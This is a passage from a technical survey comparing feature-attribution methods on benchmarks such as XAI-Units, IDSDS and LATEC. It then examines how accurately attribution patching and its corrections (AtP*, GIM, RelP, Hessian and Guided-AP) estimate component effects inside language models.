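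More accurate networks tended to have a lower IDSDS. Hesse and colleagues interpret this as evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But the test deletes one patch at a time, so it would also give low scores if the more accurate networks combined information from several patches. In that case, part of the drop would occur because one number per patch can't fully describe interactions between patches.

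Attributions of the logit also scored higher than attributions of the probability. This is a weak reason to prefer the logit, since the test measures how much the logit falls.

In another benchmark, *XAI-Units*, changing what the network relied on affected the explanations far more than changing the method did. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) pasted shapes and dinosaurs onto textured backgrounds. When every object appeared equally often on every background, DeepLIFT, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients each placed 94–96% of a convolutional network's attribution on the object. When the background helped to predict the label, the share fell to 50–53%. For a vision transformer, the share was only 68–71% even with balanced backgrounds.

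### Unit tests for explanation methods

Methods are easier to compare when we know what the network computes. OpenXAI (2022) combined real data with artificial clusters for which the correct attributions can be derived. Lee and colleagues point out that those attributions may not describe a network that has learned the task imperfectly. M4 (2023) also combined real and artificial data, but the correct attributions are known for only some of it.

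XAI-Units avoids the problem by setting the network's weights by hand. Each test isolates one kind of behaviour, just as programmers test one function of a program at a time. The tests derive the expected attribution by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, so they concern contributions rather than slopes. The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better). All the networks are handcrafted except those in the third column.

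| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting features | Conflicting features, trained network | Interacting features | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.000 | 3.287 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

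All five methods explained a weighted sum correctly, as the theory of linear models predicts, but they differed on nonlinear functions. In the conflict test, one feature can cancel another, as a fever-reducing drug can make a normal temperature uninformative. The cancellation switches off the hidden units in the handcrafted network, so the slopes are zero and gradient methods assign zero importance to both features.

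Integrated Gradients did much better on the trained network. Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the conflict over many neurons. Another likely reason is that the cancelling feature is always 0 or 1 in the data, while Integrated Gradients follows a path through the values in between. Training does not determine the network's outputs at those in-between values, so two networks can give the same outputs on the data and still get different attributions.

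The gap between 0.470 and 0.055 probably reflects too few samples, which a user can correct, rather than a flaw in KernelSHAP's definition. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's errors to fitting a linear function to a nonlinear model. But KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, however nonlinear the model is, so they should agree if they use the same baseline and enough samples.

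One failure was due to a software problem. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 on a test where some features raise all the logits equally and so cannot affect the classification. Captum, a widely used library, applied a normalisation step to the probabilities, but DeepLIFT's inventors had intended it for the logits. When the step was applied to the logits, the error was zero.

A test on a language model ranked the methods very differently. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, then scored each method by how much of its attribution fell on that word. In the version of the model that responded most reliably, removing one word at a time scored 1.000, Shapley value sampling 0.669, LIME 0.367, KernelSHAP 0.135 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. The task suits word removal because a single word controls the response. Integrated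 Gradients also evaluates the model at points between words, which do not correspond to any text.

### Is the known answer about the network or the data?

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compares five methods on tabular data, including Katakam's own new method. This method takes the gradient, strengthens the directions in which gradients were consistently large over the training data, discards the weakest directions, and multiplies the result by each feature's distance from its average. It therefore uses information from the whole training set to explain a single prediction.

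The artificial data have 20 features, but only five or six affect the label. The known answer is computed from the formula that generated the labels, and the table gives the average rank correlation with that answer. The SHAP version used here is DeepExplainer, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks.

| Method | Linear task | Sparse nonlinear task | Task with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
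| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |

These correlations are moderate partly because ties in the true attributions limit how high a method can score. On the linear task, 15 features have a true attribution of zero, and a method that gives them 15 slightly different values cannot score above about 0.76, even if it orders the other five correctly. On the other two tasks, even fewer features affect each class's score, which lowers the limit to roughly 0.52 to 0.70, depending on the class. The differences between methods are still informative, and LIME's fall from second place to last is large.

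A more serious difficulty is that the answer describes the data rather than the network the methods explain. The networks fitted their training data perfectly, including labels altered by random noise, but were only about 84% accurate on new data in the two nonlinear tasks. They may well have learned to use some of the irrelevant features. A faithful explanation would report this and lose points, while a method that filters out rarely used directions would gain points. Katakam leaves wrong predictions out of the scores for this reason, but the same problem could occur when a prediction is right. The labels also depend only on the differences between class scores, so even a perfect classifier could have logits whose slopes differ from the formula's.

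On two real datasets, Katakam applied ROAR to each method's average ranking of the features. The results were so close that no method dominated. AGOP-IxG came last of the five on census records and third on credit card records. But the census test had little power to separate the methods, because removing the features ranked most important reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy averaged about 79% to 80% over removals of up to half the features, compared with 81.5% before any removal.

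### Matching an expert's outline

*Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) examined how the details of comparing a map with an expert's annotation affect the result. It first described the maps of 15 methods by shape, such as compact regions or scattered points. It then tested four of the methods (Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient) on two artificial datasets, brain scans and chest scans.

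They annotated each object in four ways: its full region, its boundary, a box around it and a point inside it. They then ranked the annotations by how well they matched each method's maps, once with "soft" metrics, which use the attribution values, and once with "hard" metrics, which only count which pixels pass a threshold. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.67 between the soft and hard rankings on the two-dimensional artificial images and 0.42 on both the three-dimensional ones and the brain scans. On the chest scans it was −0.17, and switching between soft and hard metrics changed the best-matching annotation for three of the four methods.

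Karagoz and colleagues recommend choosing metrics that suit the shape of the explanation, such as overlap with a region for compact maps. This is reasonable for describing one method, but it makes a comparison between methods circular if each is scored with the metric that favors it. As they stress, a close match does not establish faithfulness, so their results do not show which of the four methods best describes its network.

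### Which results recur, and which reverse?

SmoothGrad seldom makes attributions better at predicting the effect of removing features, and this is the clearest result that recurs across benchmarks. In LATEC, it brought no substantial gain in faithfulness. Ordinary SmoothGrad did poorly in ROAR, and adding it to Integrated Gradients lowered the IDSDS score from 0.196 to 0.049. These tests mostly remove features instead of adding the small noise that SmoothGrad is designed for.

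LIME tends to do well when there are few features or the function is nearly linear, and badly otherwise. It matched the best methods on the linear task in Katakam's benchmark and came last on the interaction task. In LATEC, its median faithfulness rank was 16 out of 17 on images, but it had the best average on point clouds.

Integrated Gradients usually beats Gradient × Input when the question is about contributions, as it did in IDSDS and on several tests in XAI-Units. But on LATEC's point clouds, Gradient × Input had a slightly better average faithfulness rank (6.7 versus 7.5).

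Other comparisons reverse, and the cause differs from case to case:

| What changed | Methods compared | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of data | LIME and Expected Gradients, average faithfulness rank (lower is better) | Images: about 15 and 6 | Point clouds: 5.2 and 8.0 |
| Network | Integrated Gradients and Shapley value sampling, error on conflicting features | Handcrafted: 0.175 and 0.055 | Trained: 0.060 and 0.068 |
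| Metric | Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline and Grad-CAM | IDSDS: 0.255 and 0.236 | Cumulative deletion: 0.198 and 0.537 |
| The explanation's baseline | Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, IDSDS | Zero: 0.196 and 0.236 | Random noise: 0.255 and 0.236 |

The baseline row isolates its cause best, because only the baseline of Integrated Gradients changes. In the metric row, leaving out the extra training is enough to put Grad-CAM ahead, by 0.342 to 0.261. In the network row, the difference on the trained network is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so Integrated Gradients clearly caught up but did not clearly take the lead. The first row is the hardest to interpret, because LATEC needs different networks for images and point clouds, and the number of features changes too.

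### No overall winner does not mean a tie

The theorem of Han and colleagues gives a reason to expect that no method is best for every question, but one method can still be clearly preferable for a particular question. On the reliable trigger-word model, removing words scored 1.000 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. In an XAI-Units test of stability on a trained network, a small change of input moved the attributions of Gradient × Input by up to 96.6 on average, and those of Shapley value sampling by up to 1.0.

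Sarpong and Commey argue that which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually depends on which assumptions one prefers. This fits disagreements between methods that measure slopes and methods that measure contributions, but not cases where a method fails to compute what its own definition requires, such as DeepLIFT's misplaced normalisation step or a KernelSHAP estimate from too few samples.

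A near-tie can also mean that the test is too weak to tell the methods apart, as in Katakam's ROAR experiment on census records, or that all the methods do badly, as in IDSDS with 64 patches. Even a clear winner may be unreliable, as in IDSDS with the ResNet-50, where the leading method scored 0.255 and would often rank the wrong patch first.

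## How accurate are linear approximations inside language models?

Researchers can measure the error of a linear approximation inside a language model. They replace the activation of a single component, rerun the model and measure how much its output changes. The approximation predicts this change from a gradient, and its error is the difference between the predicted and measured changes. Most tests of explanation methods have no such correct answer to compare with.

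### Activation patching and attribution patching

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a logit for every token that might come next. Most are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads and an MLP. Attention heads move information between token positions, while the MLP, a small network of units called neurons, processes each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components take as input.

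A standard test is name identification. A model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A contrasting prompt swaps the two roles, so the right answer becomes "John". Activation patching then takes three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but replace one component's activation a with its value a′ from the contrasting prompt, and let the later layers respond.
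3. Record the change in a score, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

If F(a) is the score as a function of that activation, then

true effect = F(a′) − F(a)

Every component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. With d = a′ − a, and g the gradient of the score at a,

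estimated effect = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …

This is Gradient × Input with the sign reversed and the contrasting activation as the baseline. The estimate only has to be accurate at a′, so the neighbourhood is precisely defined.

The choice of contrasting prompt still affects what is tested. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that replacing a name with a random one changes the task to testing whether the model prefers the right name to a random name.

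### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Researchers often use attribution patching to shortlist components, then check those components with activation patching. The check catches overestimates, but a component whose estimate is far too low never reaches the shortlist. Kramár and colleagues identify two causes of such misses.

The first is saturation. An attention head scores each position it can read by comparing a query vector with that position's key vector. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. If only one key changes, its weight is 1/(1 + exp(−s)), where s is its score relative to the others. If the patch lowers s from 5 to −5, the weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007. But the slope at s = 5 is only 0.0066, so the linear estimate is a fall of 0.07.

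Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP*, addresses this problem by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 11% too large, the estimated total is almost zero. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves only the direct effect of 1.0, which keeps the average away from zero.

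In an example with Pythia-12B, using the exact attention weights accounted for most of the improvement for attention components. There is weaker evidence that the second fix works by undoing cancellation. Of the three MLP components with the worst misses that it corrected, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation, but the third had no direct effect.

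### Components that cover for each other

Exact patching can also give a near-zero effect for something that matters. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) consider a head that splits its attention equally between two tokens carrying the same information. Lowering one attention score shifts the weight to the other token, so the head's output changes only when both scores are lowered. They call this attention self-repair and found it in every input they examined.

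The gradient vanishes for the same reason. If sₖ is the attention weight of token k, and gₖ is the slope of the output with respect to that weight, then

slope for score j = sⱼ × [sum over k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)]

The two matching tokens have equal slopes, so their difference is zero, and all other tokens have weights close to zero.

Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways:

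1. It computes the slopes of the softmax as if attention were more evenly spread. Weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07, so the third token now contributes to the slope.
2. It treats the scaling factor in normalisation layers as a constant. These layers rescale the residual stream, so weakening one component's output would otherwise strengthen the rest.
3. It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

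The third change halves the linear estimate to correct for interactions. In the earlier example of x₁ × x₂, the linear estimate for setting both features to zero was twice the true fall. The same error occurs when a query and a key are both proportional to one input. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too crude for a component that affects the query more than the key.

The first change makes GIM estimate the effect of altering several attention scores together. Edin and colleagues write that the causal question determines whether to estimate a joint or an individual effect. GIM assumes that all the interacting scores change at once, which may be false for a particular patch.

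### Relevance propagation in place of gradients

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Its rules treat attention weights and normalisation factors as constants. For the activation function GELU, they replace the slope at x with GELU(x)/x, the average slope between zero and x. This is exact when a patch sets the neuron's input to zero, but a patch from a contrasting prompt usually sets it to another value.

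RelP matched activation patching much more closely than attribution patching did on 100 pairs of name-identification prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP. Across eight models, the gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Correlation ignores scale, so estimates that were all double the true effects could still have a correlation of 1. RelP also holds the attention weights constant, so it assigns no effect to a component that only influences where a later head attends. Edin and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier version of LRP for transformers.

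An estimate of an input word's effect is usually checked against the change in output when that word is left out. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares these changes with the results of two versions of LRP in BERT, a transformer trained further on the review datasets SST and IMDB. CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant, while AttnLRP also sends relevance back through the softmax. The deletion score in the table compares removing the least relevant words first with removing the most relevant first. Higher is better in every column.

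| Method | Correlation with single removals, SST | Correlation with single removals, IMDB | Deletion score, SST | Deletion score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact single removals | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

Bypassing the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB, which has longer texts. In tests that changed one layer at a time or several together, the gains came mostly from the middle and later layers. You et al. attribute the softmax's error partly to linearisation, since a local slope is a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole word.

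The exact effects of removing single words had the lowest deletion score of the first three methods on both datasets. Deletion removes many words one after another, so a method can score well on it without predicting the effect of any single removal. You and colleagues also divided each list of attributions by its sum before computing the correlations. Dividing by a negative sum reverses every sign, which could pull the average correlation towards zero.

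You et al. also show that AttnLRP's attributions depend on the order of multiplication. For x₁ × x₂ × x₃ at (2, 3, 4), AttnLRP assigns the three features scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two first, but 12, 6 and 6 if the network multiplies the last two first. In both networks, setting any one feature to zero lowers the output by 24.

### Finding circuits: the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

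Researchers often estimate effects to find a circuit, the set of components and connections that a model uses for a task. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits. It covers name identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B.

The benchmark keeps the connections that a method ranks highest, patches all the others from the contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the model's logit difference remains. A ratio of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with everything patched. The test covers ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and produces two scores:

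- CPR is the average ratio over all sizes, and higher is better. It rewards finding connections that help the model, and can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out connections that work against the right answer.
- CMD is the average distance between the ratio and 1, so 0 is best. It rewards finding every influential connection, helpful or harmful.

On average, the best method for both scores was a version of attribution patching with Integrated Gradients. It moves the whole input from one prompt to the other in five steps and averages the gradients. The table shows some of the CMD scores. Mueller and colleagues could not run exact patching on the larger models because it takes too long.

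| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B, harder science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| With Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

Exact patching did best on GPT-2 but far worse than the linear estimates on Qwen-2.5. It also did worse than a random ranking in a small model trained to contain a known circuit, scoring 0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect. Mueller and colleagues suggest they ran it on too few examples. They also note that patching each connection separately may not predict what happens when thousands change together. Even exact estimates of single effects could therefore produce a poor circuit.

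GIM later reached an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the Integrated Gradients version and 0.93 for plain attribution patching. Its CMD was about the same as that of Integrated Gradients. Because CMD ignores the signs of the attributions, Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful connections from harmful ones. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks for Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two.

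### A formula for the error and a reliability score

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, study the effect of one component at a time. They start from the second-order Taylor term:

error = ½dᵀHd + remainder

Here H is the Hessian of the score with respect to the component's activation, so it includes the effects of all later layers. The remainder is at most L|d|³/6, where |d| is the length of the step and L bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the step.

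The reliability score compares the missing term with the estimate:

reliability score = size of ½dᵀHd / size of the estimated effect

A low score is good, despite the name. A score near 0 means the second-order term barely changes the estimate, while a score of 1 means the term is as large as the estimate and could cancel it. In the example of saturated attention, the score is 4.9. Computing the score takes one extra backward pass, because differentiating gᵀd gives Hd without building the whole Hessian.

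In Pythia-410M, the score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the true relative error. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. Most of its mistakes involved components whose patch or true effect was tiny. Outside the lowest quarter on either measure, the score ranked an unreliable estimate above a reliable one more than 97% of the time. In GPT-2, correcting only the components with a score of at least 0.1 achieved 97% of the gain from correcting all of them, using 28% of the compute.

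### Correcting the estimate

The correction adds ½dᵀHd to the linear estimate, where d is the step and H is the Hessian. This term can overshoot when the step is long, as with the sharp softplus earlier. The multi-step version divides d into K equal smaller steps, recomputes the gradient and Hessian at the start of each, and adds up the results. This divides the upper bound on the remainder by K².

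An attention weight shows both effects. If its relative score falls from 1 to −4, the weight falls by 0.71, from 0.73 to 0.02. The linear approximation predicts a fall of 0.98. A single correction changes the predicted fall to 2.12, which is impossible because the weight must stay between 0 and 1. Using five steps instead gives a predicted fall of 0.73.

Zhang and Wang tested linear approximations of how attention heads affect the log-probability of the correct token, in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took the five heads with the largest true effects and divided the approximation's average error on those heads by the range of true effects.

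| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 77.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |

The correction nearly removed the error on some tasks and barely reduced it on others. On Pythia-410M, one correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Five steps brought the error slightly below its original level.

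Curvature may not explain the error that remains. Zhang and Wang also tested Integrated Gradients on one head at a time. With enough steps, this method should bring the error close to zero, provided that the estimate and the measured effect refer to the same change. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, however, the error was still 40.6% after ten steps, almost the same as with the five-step correction. On Pythia-410M, it was 17.3% after ten steps and 18.5% after 35. This plateau suggests another source of error, such as a mismatch in how the experiment computes the estimate and the measured effect.

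The amount of compute the method needs is also less clear than it seems. Zhang and Wang say it needs little on large models because they compute one Hessian-vector product for all components and take each component's share from it. But that share includes the component's interactions with all the others, whereas the true effect comes from patching the component alone. Removing the interactions takes a separate Hessian-vector product for each component.

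GIM did worse than attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks where Zhang and Wang compared them. This is less surprising if GIM estimates the effect of joint changes while the test patches a single head. GIM does better than attribution patching on the connections in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. There, the multi-step correction beat both plain attribution patching and the Integrated Gradients version on CPR and CMD in five of six settings, and GIM's published CPR is higher than the multi-step correction's in five of the six and equal to it in the other.

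Even for single heads, how well GIM performs depends on which heads are tested. Zhang and Wang ran a smaller test on Pythia-410M that covered heads in general instead of the five with the largest effects. They reported errors of 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.6% for GIM and 1.0% for one correction.

### Why a component's own curvature is a poor guide

A cheaper correction would use only the curvature of the patched component. Suppose a neuron turns its input z into f(z), and the rest of the network turns that into a score M. By the chain rule,

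second derivative of the score = M″ × (f′)² + M′ × f″

The neuron's own curvature, f″, appears only in the last term. Where f is a straight line, f″ is zero, but later layers can still make the score curve. When later layers depend only weakly on the neuron, M′ and M″ are small, so even a sharp bend in f has little effect on the score. An attention head's output enters the residual stream through linear operations, so any curvature in its effect on the score comes from later layers.

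Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the local curvature, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting with f″ alone produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. This comparison is somewhat unfair to local methods, because f″ and the second derivative of the score have different units. A better local correction would multiply f″ by M′, which attribution patching already computes, but it would still omit the term M″ × (f′)².

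### Wrong sizes, useful rankings

For a shortlist, the order of the components matters more than the sizes of their effects. Kendall's tau between the ranking by attribution patching and the ranking by true effect ranged from 0.35 for name identification in Pythia-410M to 0.72 for factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. In the Gemma-2-2B case, the estimates for the top five heads had an error of 52%, so estimates can be quite wrong in size and still put components in roughly the right order.

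The Hessian correction changed tau by at most 0.015, but it could change which components made a shortlist. One head in GPT-2, known for detecting repeated names, has a true effect of 0.77 and ranks 7th of 144. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.17 and ranked it 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. With the correction, the estimated top 20 contained all of the true top 20, up from 19. In another GPT-2 task, completing a range of years, the multi-step correction raised the overlap between the estimated and true top five from 70% to 83%.

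### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

In Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, the same two researchers and a colleague give up on deriving the error and measure part of it. Their method, Guided-AP, patches 256 neurons in a layer exactly:

1. Choose 64 neurons with estimates of all sizes, and find the median error of their estimates.
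2. Patch the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates, and use their true effects.
3. Add the median error to the estimates for all the neurons that remain unpatched.

The third step helps because the errors on one prompt often have the same sign. Guided-AP reduced the error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B, the largest model in these studies, compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median from only the neurons with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

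Plain attribution patching was already accurate in a layer of Gemma-2-9B with 14,336 neurons, where its errors added up to only 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect. Guided-AP reduced this to between 0.7% and 1.2%. These results differ from those for heads partly because they cover the whole layer, while the results for heads cover only the five largest effects. Patching one neuron may also be a smaller step than patching a whole head.

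The same comparison weakens the case for using the Hessian correction on neurons. Correcting only 256 of the 14,336 neurons with four steps took about 132 seconds per layer, while patching every neuron exactly took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task, and left no error.

Guided-AP can also use earlier prompts to estimate each component's typical error. Zhang and colleagues measured some heads' effects exactly on 50 sets of prompts, then used the results to correct the heads' estimated average effects on 100 new sets without any further patching. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% and 79% in two Qwen models, so the errors in attribution patching were much the same on new facts as on old ones.

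On name identification in Qwen2.5-7B, the learned correction increased the error by 52%. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. The method mostly measured heads on prompts where their estimates were large, and their errors on those prompts may not have been typical. Anyone reusing a correction should therefore check it by exact patching on a random sample of the new prompts.
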